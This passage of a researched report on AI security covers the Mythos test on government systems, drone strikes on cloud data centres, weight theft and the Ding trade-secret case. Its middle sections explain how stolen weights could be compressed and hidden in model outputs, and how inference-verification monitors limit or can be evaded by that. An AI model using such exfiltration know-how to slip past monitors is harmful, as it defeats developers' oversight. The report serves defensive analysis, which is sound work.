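When The Economist quoted Warner, social media users turned his words into "NSA confirms a breach". Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, replied that it would be a mistake to take the line literally. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out the caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Straight Arrow describes the test as the NSA probing its own classified networks, while Virtual Uncle says it is more likely that the test used replicas. No official has publicly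 confirmed either account.

More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, other developers' models could do similar work for someone without permission, which makes the episode more worrying in that respect.

The evidence supports only the claim that Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in sensitive government systems during an authorised test. It does not establish that the model got into "almost all" of them. No one has published how long a skilled human team would have needed with the same access, so conclusions about the model's speed would be premature.

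### Sabotage, outages and drones

Attackers have already sabotaged AI software by planting malicious instructions in Amazon Q Developer and releasing compromised versions of LiteLLM. The most destructive attack on the computers that run AI was physical.

On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon warned the physical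 damage would prolong recovery. Later that month, drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain operations again. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* adds that an Iranian news agency had listed the Gulf offices of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among potential targets.

*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes failures in banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. It also reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud and has not disclosed whether the strikes affected it. The facilities supported many services besides AI, so the attack shows how exposed the machines are, but not how much harm losing an AI service would do.

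The outages of November 2026 are weaker evidence of attack. They affected Microsoft platforms and systems at the NSA and the Department of Agriculture, and some people suspected AI. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of them to technical problems, although the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident. Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*, reports that Warner, then about to become chairman of the Intelligence Committee, did not believe that rogue AI or foreign actors were responsible.

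### One failure, many victims

Cloud companies protect customers by dividing each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and network connections. A bank can run its systems in several zones and keep working if one fails. Suppose a region has three zones and each is down 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two are down at once is

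3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

which comes to about two and a half hours a year. But the calculation holds only if nothing strikes several zones together. A faulty update can do that, and so can a hostile air force. The March strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline on the same day, so customers who had spread their work within the region, as they are supposed to, could still lose service. Amazon urged those in the affected regions to move their workloads elsewhere, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. That works for a customer whose data the law allows to leave the country and who prepared for the move.

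AI adds another shared layer. A bank, its payment processor and its call centre might buy assistants from three firms that all rent the same model from one developer. The bank's contracts would show three suppliers, but all three assistants would stop if the model failed. Replacing a model is also harder than moving a database, because another model responds differently to the same instructions and the customer has to test it before relying on it.

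In June 2026 a government order caused a failure of this kind without an attacker. The Trump administration directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Straight Arrow notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, was among those that lost access to Mythos. A foreign ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost that service, however well the ministry had secured its network.

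Attackers also benefit from shared suppliers. In the ConnectWise case, a compromise involving one backup service gave them more than 2,000 other potential targets.

### Who has gained more?

AI has also helped defenders a great deal. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most servers, had received over a thousand fixes in one month. If a developer fixes a flaw before criminals exploit it, they can't use it against an up-to-date system. These successes are hard to count because an attack that fails for lack of a flaw leaves no incident to report, so any comparison based on incidents will make defenders look worse than they are.

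Even so, attackers seem to have gained more so far. A fix protects only those who install it, and many organisations are slow to do so. Those that hurry may break something, which reportedly caused this autumn's aviation and banking outages. Attackers can use a new tool the day they download it. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favour attackers at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

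The NCSC had already argued in September, in *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacking agent can fail a thousand times with little consequence, while a defensive agent that wrongly cuts off a hospital's server does the same kind of harm as an attacker. The FBI nonetheless wants organisations to automate a few urgent steps, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, and have staff review them afterwards. These steps are a sensible place to start, since a person who takes three hours to respond may be too late.

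So far AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, and organisations with poor basic security have suffered most. Defenders can still spot many of these attacks by the heavy traffic they produce, but the NCSC warns that this may change if developers of future frameworks prioritise stealth.

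## Could a foreign state steal a leading model's weights?

A foreign state could probably steal a leading model's weights, though nobody has publicly confirmed a case. The research organisation RAND (2024) points out that attackers have breached US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. Few AI developers are likely to be better defended than all of those. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The size of the weights gives them some protection, because a leading model can fill a terabyte or more and a remote thief has to move all of it out before the owner notices.

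### What the thief gets

Whoever copies the weights gets the result of training without paying for it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs chips and the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. But the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

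Anthropic could shut out the spies who misused Claude Code in 2025, but it could not shut out a foreign intelligence service running a stolen copy on its own machines. The stolen copy would also lack any filters that the developer runs around the model, because they are separate from the weights. The model would still be trained to refuse some requests, but a thief can remove those refusals with further training, as people already do with open-weight models. The weights also help an attacker target the model's remaining customers, because the attacker can use them to calculate adversarial examples instead of searching for them.

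A state that stole a model's weights would get no customers and only some of the know-how needed to build the next model. Serving millions of users also takes many chips. The state would still have to do most of the work of building a world-leading AI company, but much less to give its spies an unrestricted hacking assistant.

### RAND's catalogue of attacks

Researchers studying weight theft have since borrowed much of their vocabulary from the RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The study lists 38 attack vectors (ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights) in nine categories.

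| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that nobody has reported |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a weakness planted in a security product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less well-guarded copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Compromising machine-learning software |
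| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping on communications |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods, though usually against other kinds of target. The range of methods makes defence hard, because a developer that fixes every software flaw on the day it appears can still lose its weights to an employee who sells them to pay off debts.

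RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, based on their resources and abilities:

- OC1: amateurs.
- OC2: professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence services.
- OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

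The classes describe operations, not countries, so the same intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND also defined a security level to match each class.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six national security officials, and collected estimates of how feasible each vector was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. These estimates are judgments, not observations of actual thefts, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published scores are a rough consensus rather than a true average, because some people gave ranges or only remarks. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security, and the operation counts as a success if it brings the thief a step closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore does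 not mean that a whole theft would probably succeed, especially against a developer with unusually good security.

The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but disagreed much more about states, so the study's estimates for states are the least certain. The study rated eight of the vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Nevo and colleagues think their estimates may be too low, because many national security experts told them that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it fits the cases in which states used a technique for years or decades before anyone else discovered it.

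### The defender's arithmetic

Suppose that a thief has already broken into a server and can read the weights. If the server's job is to answer customers' questions, its owner knows roughly how much data it needs to send out and can cap the rest. Let S be the size of the weights, R the most the thief can send out in a day, and c the factor by which the thief can compress the weights first. Removing them takes

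T = S/(cR) days.

If the defender has a probability p of detecting the theft on any given day, independent of other days, a theft that takes T days goes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

Stealing one terabyte of weights through a network that limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day would take 100 days. If the chance of detection is 2 percent a day, the thief would go undetected in 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, of attempts. If the thief can compress the weights sixteenfold, the theft would take about 6 days and go undetected in 88 percent of attempts, with no change in the defender's network.

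A fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification, because a thief who sends more data each day is probably easier to spot. If the daily risk rose in proportion to the amount sent, the total risk would depend only on the total volume, so sending the data more slowly would not help the thief. Compression would still help by shrinking that volume.

The formula also assumes that the data leaves over the network. R does not apply to an insider with a portable drive, and the experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders were a significant risk. It might not apply to someone with access to the hardware either. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how other tenants, neighbouring chips or a person in the building could reach the weights in a chip's memory without going through the software that serves customers. The paper's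 defence scatters the weights around the memory so that an outsider would struggle to interpret a raw copy. The paper presents this as a complement to confidential computing that aims to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. It does not protect against someone who controls the server's operating system.

### How small can stolen weights get?

Companies already compress models, typically up to fourfold, but the compressed version has to run efficiently. A thief can accept a damaged file and repair it later with extra training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much more a thief can compress a model this way.

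Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, and then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the amount used in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. They call this sixteenfold compression, but they reduced each weight to 1.15 bits, so the factor is closer to fourteen for weights stored in the usual 16 bits. At that factor, the theft in the example above would take 7 days instead of 6.

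The exam score also makes the repair look better than it was. On ordinary web text, the model's average error rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, so it gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before.

Results on a model with 7 billion weights were much weaker. At roughly tenfold compression its exam score dropped from 70.5 to 48.5, and even at about fivefold it lost five points. The researchers had retrained this model on only a twentieth as much text, so a thief who retrained it for longer might do better. Their most alarming figure, 160-fold compression of a model with 70 billion weights, is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They lacked the resources to test whether the compressed model still worked. Larger models may well be easier to compress, but this evidence is too weak to justify planning around a factor of 160.

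Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take from a popular service. Their model is about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights, and has 100 million daily users. The thief controls 200,000 of the accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers that those accounts receive. Their formula and estimates give these times:

| What an average user receives each day | Days without compression | Days with 32-fold compression |
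|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 | 188 |
| Text and one image | 118 | 3.7 |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 | 0.2 |

The kind of product matters even more than compression. Adding speech to a text and image service gives a thief about twenty times as much traffic to hide in, unless the company keeps the weights on separate servers that send out only text. These estimates rest on assumptions that favor the thief. The 32-fold compression exceeds what worked well on the small model, and 200,000 accounts is the most the researchers thought could escape notice.

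### Tracing and slowing a thief

Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress, but gained only 3 to 10 percent. They had more success with a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records where and when the owner stored that copy. Adding it to one layer of a model took a tenth of a second. The owner could still read the whole record after further training of the sort a thief might do. The researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately erase it, and heavy compression by a thief might also damage it.

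A watermark can help investigators find the server that leaked and prove where a copy came from, which should worry a company that hopes to sell a stolen model. It is less useful against an intelligence service, because the owner has to examine the stolen weights to read the mark, and a state can keep them on secret computers indefinitely.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch the theft while it is happening. A computer derives a model's random choices from a starting number called a seed, so the same model with the same input and seed should give nearly the same answer every time. Rounding differences cause occasional changes, but in the paper's experiments only about 2 percent of tokens were in doubt. A thief who hides data in the answers has to change tokens, and most of those changes will look wrong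 to someone who repeats the calculation.

The check works in three steps:

1. The company logs every input, output and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server reruns a secret random sample with a trusted copy of the model. It can process a whole answer in one pass, which makes checking cheaper than writing the answer in the first place.
3. If too many tokens are ones the model was unlikely to produce, the security team investigates.

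A thief can still hide data wherever the checker would accept more than one token. Choosing among k acceptable tokens can convey at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. If 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the thief can send at most 0.02 bits per token on average. A free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could convey almost 17 bits.

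On a model with 30 billion weights, the checker held the leak below 0.5 percent of what the thief could otherwise have sent. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200. But they assume the weights can't be compressed. If a thief could compress them sixteenfold, the theft would take between 12 and 13 days with the checker, compared with an hour and a half without it.

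These results hold only if the checking server and the logs can be trusted, the thief cannot predict which answers the company will check, and the weights can leave only through the model's answers. The method does not prevent theft from backups or developers' laptops, or through the hardware routes that Jain and colleagues describe. Rinberg and colleagues used ordinary prompts, and a thief might find others that leave more tokens in doubt. Even so, the method is probably the most promising of these defences against a remote thief, because it limits an attack that the company has otherwise failed to notice.

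### The record so far

As of December 2025 there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and none seems to have come to light in the year since. This depends on whether leaks count as theft. RAND's researchers already knew of one leading model, and arguably a second, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered. The leaked models were Meta's, in 2023, and Mistral's, in early 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in, and both companies publish many of their models' weights anyway.

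Several incidents in 2026 came close to such a theft. In April, a handful of people in a private online chat used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without permission (Fortune, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used earlier leaks about the company's habits to guess where to find the model. There is no sign that they copied it.

In May, hackers took about 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software kit and said its core systems were unaffected.

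In a June case, the extortion group FulcrumSec claimed to have spent more than two months inside the networks of the drug maker Novo Nordisk and taken over a terabyte of data, including "internal AI model information". According to *Novo Nordisk hack claims $32m extortion attempt* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the company acknowledged the claims but did not confirm what was in the data. If the group is telling the truth, it took roughly 20 gigabytes a day. Drug companies do not guard their networks as they would if they held a leading AI model, but stealing that much data from a large company is realistic.

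Companies also know about breaches that the public does not. A hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, because no customer or partner data had been stolen and the hacker seemed to have no government ties, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The music generator Suno discovered a breach of its source code in November 2025, but the breach became widely known only the following summer. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* quotes the company as saying that the code was mostly outdated. Both companies noticed the breaches, but a developer might never find out that someone had copied its weights.

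The clean record is therefore weaker evidence against theft by a spy agency than against theft by criminals. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone puts the chance of a past theft at 30 percent. Criminals usually have to advertise what they have stolen to sell it or extort money, so a theft by criminals might have a 90 percent chance of becoming public. Hearing of no theft should then lower the estimate to about 4 percent. A spy agency has strong reasons to keep its thefts secret. If they have only a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the estimate falls only to about 26 percent. These inputs are guesses, but the two results would still differ if the inputs changed by fairly large amounts.

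NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models through huge numbers of requests. A company that had the weights could have generated the same answers on its own machines, without buying accounts or evading blocks. The alleged campaigns are therefore indirect evidence that the six companies did not have those models' weights. They are much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence services, which might hold weights and not share them.

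### How long would a stolen model stay valuable?

Leading models go out of date quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic said that many other companies might have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). A thief who needed 200 days to steal such a model might finish around the time that competitors caught up. Free open-weight models reduce the value of a theft further. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say that these models are closing the gap between China and the United States. A state has little reason to risk an intelligence operation for a model similar to one it can download for free.

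This is a good reason to slow thieves down even where a company can't keep them out. The argument is strongest for commercial theft, because a stolen product has to compete with whatever else is on sale. A model that can find and exploit software flaws keeps that ability when a better one appears, although its victims may by then have used newer models to fix some of the flaws. A year-old model without safeguards could still be a large improvement for a state that cannot train anything comparable.

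Mythos was probably most valuable to a thief in the spring of 2026, when only Anthropic's chosen partners had it and few defenders had dealt with the flaws it could find. Developers often hold their best models back for testing before release, and a copy stolen during that period would give a state the longest lead. An intruder who stays hidden in the developer's network can also steal the next model, so that continued access may be more serious than the loss of one set of weights.

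## What else do economic spies take, and what can the courts do?

Besides model weights, economic spies take know-how about building and running AI. This know-how may be worth as much to a foreign state as the weights, and it is harder to guard because employees need it to do their jobs. Courts can punish a thief they can reach, but it is much harder to prove that the thief meant to help a foreign government. In January 2026 American prosecutors won the first jury conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but in August the judge overturned that part of the verdict.

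### What a stolen method is worth

RAND followed its study of weight theft with one on know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). This know-how includes better ways of training a model, cheap refinements after training, and methods for running the finished model faster or getting better answers from it. One refinement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training. A rival who had learned of it before its inventors published it could have made every later model more useful, though the rival would not have gained a working model.

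A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, but gets only one model. Using a stolen method also requires chips, data and capable engineers. For a state that has all of these, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

They cite an estimate that lets one put a rough number on this. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If a theft saves a rival m months of such progress, the rival needs less computing power by a factor of

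2^(m/8),

which is about 2.8 for one year and 8 for two. That would matter a great deal to a country short of advanced chips. But the formula overstates what a theft brings, because researchers published many of the methods behind this progress and a rival can use those for nothing. Rivals also make discoveries of their own. The Chinese developer DeepSeek competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the computing power, at least partly because of better methods.

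### Guarding what people know

A company can keep model weights on a few servers and ban copies on laptops, but it can't confine a training method this way, because the method is in code, design documents, chat messages and the heads of the people who use it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the shortest. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

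Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, six of which are new because they apply specifically to insights. These include spying through a window, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, hiring former employees for what they know, and drawing secrets out of someone in apparently casual conversation (elicitation). The 20 experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who innocently say too much at a conference. An AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may also show restricted research to an employee who isn't supposed to see it. As in the earlier study, these are expert judgments.

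The study defines five insight security levels, each matched to the attacker class with the same number. A company needs a suitable level of protection for its weights before it adds these measures.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private test copies of models | Minimal |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
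| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, clipboard controls, software that flags unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Networks cut off from the internet, soundproof rooms, rules on travel, duty to report relationships | Reshapes the organisation |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe |

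Compartments are the main defence at the higher levels. Each employee knows only one part of the work, so a single spy or careless talker cannot give away everything. But this can slow research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and at the fifth level nobody is allowed to belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. The experts generally agreed that strong security is both necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets are worth the expense. Experts from traditional cybersecurity also doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, which most experts with an intelligence background considered essential.

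### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs AI tasks in the company's supercomputing data centres, so he had permission to read documents about those centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied the contents of internal documents into the Notes application on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He began on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year.

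He took 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, by the government's count. The trial focused on 105 that prosecutors said contained trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. These documents described Google's own AI chips, the systems that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer, the software that distributes work among them, and a custom network card. Much of this is knowledge of hardware, so only part of it would count as algorithmic insight in RAND's sense. But like algorithmic insight, it is hard to guard because engineers have to read it to do their jobs.

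Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. That November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing through MiraclePlus, a programme that funds start-ups. Zhisuan stated in a company document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

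Google restricted the documents to staff whose work concerned them, logged file transfers and ran software meant to prevent data loss, but these measures didn't stop Ding. On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files while in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier files. Google learned of them only on 29 December, 19 months after the first upload, after it found out about the Beijing pitch and went back through its logs. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

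RAND's third level is meant to stop insiders like Ding, and a control on copying from sensitive documents might have stopped him on the first day. But Google already had several similar measures. It also had the records it needed to catch him, yet nobody noticed his uploads until there was another reason to suspect him.

### Two offences

Prosecutors charged Ding under two sections of US law. Both cover anyone who knowingly steals, copies or receives a trade secret, and they differ mainly in the intent prosecutors must prove.

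| | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended benefit | Intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one | Intends an economic benefit for anyone other than the owner |
| Harm to the owner | No need to prove intent to harm | Intends or knows that the theft will injure the owner |
| Maximum prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
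| Maximum fine per count for an individual | $5 million | $250,000 |

Information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. That is why several paragraphs of the indictment describe Google's guards, badges and training courses. If a company with careless security loses valuable information, the law may not treat that information as a trade secret.

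Ding tried to get the espionage charges dismissed before trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored him and that he had never disclosed anything. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments. The law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and the benefit to the foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as economic. Chhabria nevertheless warned that he found it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than take an opportunity it offered him.

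On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven under each section. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives the main evidence that he meant to help China's government. In late 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. He also planned to work with two state-controlled entities on a supercomputer and custom chips. His lawyer told the jury that he "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

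### The intent that prosecutors could not prove

The dates were a problem because guilt under the law depends on what a thief intended or knew when he committed the theft. Ding copied the documents between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state bodies came from the following autumn.

Prosecutors answered that a jury could infer that he had planned to work with the state from the beginning, which Chhabria called "too great a leap". They also argued that he had committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. Chhabria doubted that moving already stolen information was a new theft. He added at a June hearing that prosecutors had never put this theory to the jury, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports.

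He upheld the seven theft convictions on 29 June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts. His reasons, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), were that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that Ding intended to give officials the secrets. At most, by late 2023, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

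The last point goes beyond timing and may be the harder one for prosecutors. A person who hopes to sell a state a supercomputer built from stolen designs may care only about the sale, even though the state would surely get some benefit and Chhabria had himself read "benefit" broadly a year earlier. If other courts follow Chhabria, section 1831 will probably be of little use against thieves who work for themselves, even where the state is an obvious customer. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* describes Ding's theft, on the trial evidence, as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which does not suggest that he was carrying out a government's plan.

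On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. The sentence looks like a weak deterrent to other engineers, since the seven theft counts alone carried up to 70 years and the restitution is only slightly more than a year of the salary Rongshu had offered him.

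Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. Because a jury convicted him of espionage, the appeals court could restore that verdict without a new trial.

### Sanctions where courts cannot reach

Criminal courts also struggle to reach the companies that might profit. In July 2026, after 15 years, the Justice Department dropped its charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, and three subsidiaries. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) notes that the dismissal was with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring the charges again.

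Sanctions are quicker. On 19 October the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law, against Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. The entry for one of these investment entities, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes its property under US jurisdiction and bans all transactions with it except the import of goods. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets. This finding doesn't require a trial or any intent to help a government, so Ding's acquittal was no obstacle. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and no court has examined what MiraclePlus knew about the documents.

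The United States first used this law in February 2026, in a case unconnected to China. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes sanctions on the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates over secrets stolen from an American company.

China's commerce ministry called the October sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry attributed China's progress in AI to basic research, investment and independent innovation, and denied that trade secret theft had contributed. This claim and the jury's theft verdict can both be true, because prosecutors did not have to show that anyone in China had used Google's documents.

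### More than 300 incidents

QOSHE's *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay by Heiding and Inglis first published in Foreign Affairs, places Ding's case in a much longer history. It cites a catalogue by researchers at Harvard and Berkeley of over 300 serious cases of Chinese hacking and theft of commercial secrets between 1995 and 2024, or about ten a year. Heiding and Inglis write that the United States failed to secure its assets in every case.

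A list of successful thefts would look the same however many attempts American companies had stopped, so it can't give a success rate. Because it covers only China, it can't show whether other countries steal more or less. It also leaves out undiscovered thefts. The list is good evidence that such theft has been persistent and serious, but poor evidence of how much China's progress depends on it.

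The evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. The Chinese company Sinovel took wind-turbine software from American Superconductor in 2011 and later sold turbines containing it in the United States. The theft cost American Superconductor hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value. Heiding and Inglis also point to Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company that hackers stole from in 2004 and that went bankrupt in 2009, but other causes could explain the bankruptcy. They say Ding passed Google's secrets to Chinese companies, but prosecutors never had to prove that he did.

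### Ideas that spread without spies

Much of the know-how that companies guard will reach their rivals anyway. Researchers publish, as the inventors of the transformer and of reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and others in the field build on their work. Products also reveal ideas. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, competitors know that this works and can look for their own way to do it. Engineers who change jobs can legally take their general skills with them but not their employer's secrets, and the two are often hard to tell apart in a field where a valuable secret may fit into two sentences.

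This reduces the value of strict secrecy for any idea that others are likely to find within months. Secrecy may also slow researchers' progress by preventing them from discussing their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open whether society gains or loses when general improvements in AI spread. They worry more about cheap refinements that could help a small group make a public model dangerous.

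### The cost of suspicion

The Justice Department has overreached before. Its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, aimed to stop economic espionage but also led to a number of cases solely about researchers' alleged failure to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. The American Institute of Physics reported that the department saw such concealment as part of a systematic effort by China to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything. Critics said the department was prosecuting people for minor paperwork errors.

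Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, stood trial on charges of hiding his ties to a Beijing university from NASA, which funded his research. The first trial ended without a verdict, and in 2021 a judge acquitted him. Arnold & Porter (2021) explain that NASA had received the research it paid for and that prosecutors could not show he knew its funding restriction applied to Chinese universities. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the initiative political manipulation. Criticism also came from within the United States, where Asian American groups welcomed the ruling and Hu's lawyer accused the FBI of concocting a crime, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*.

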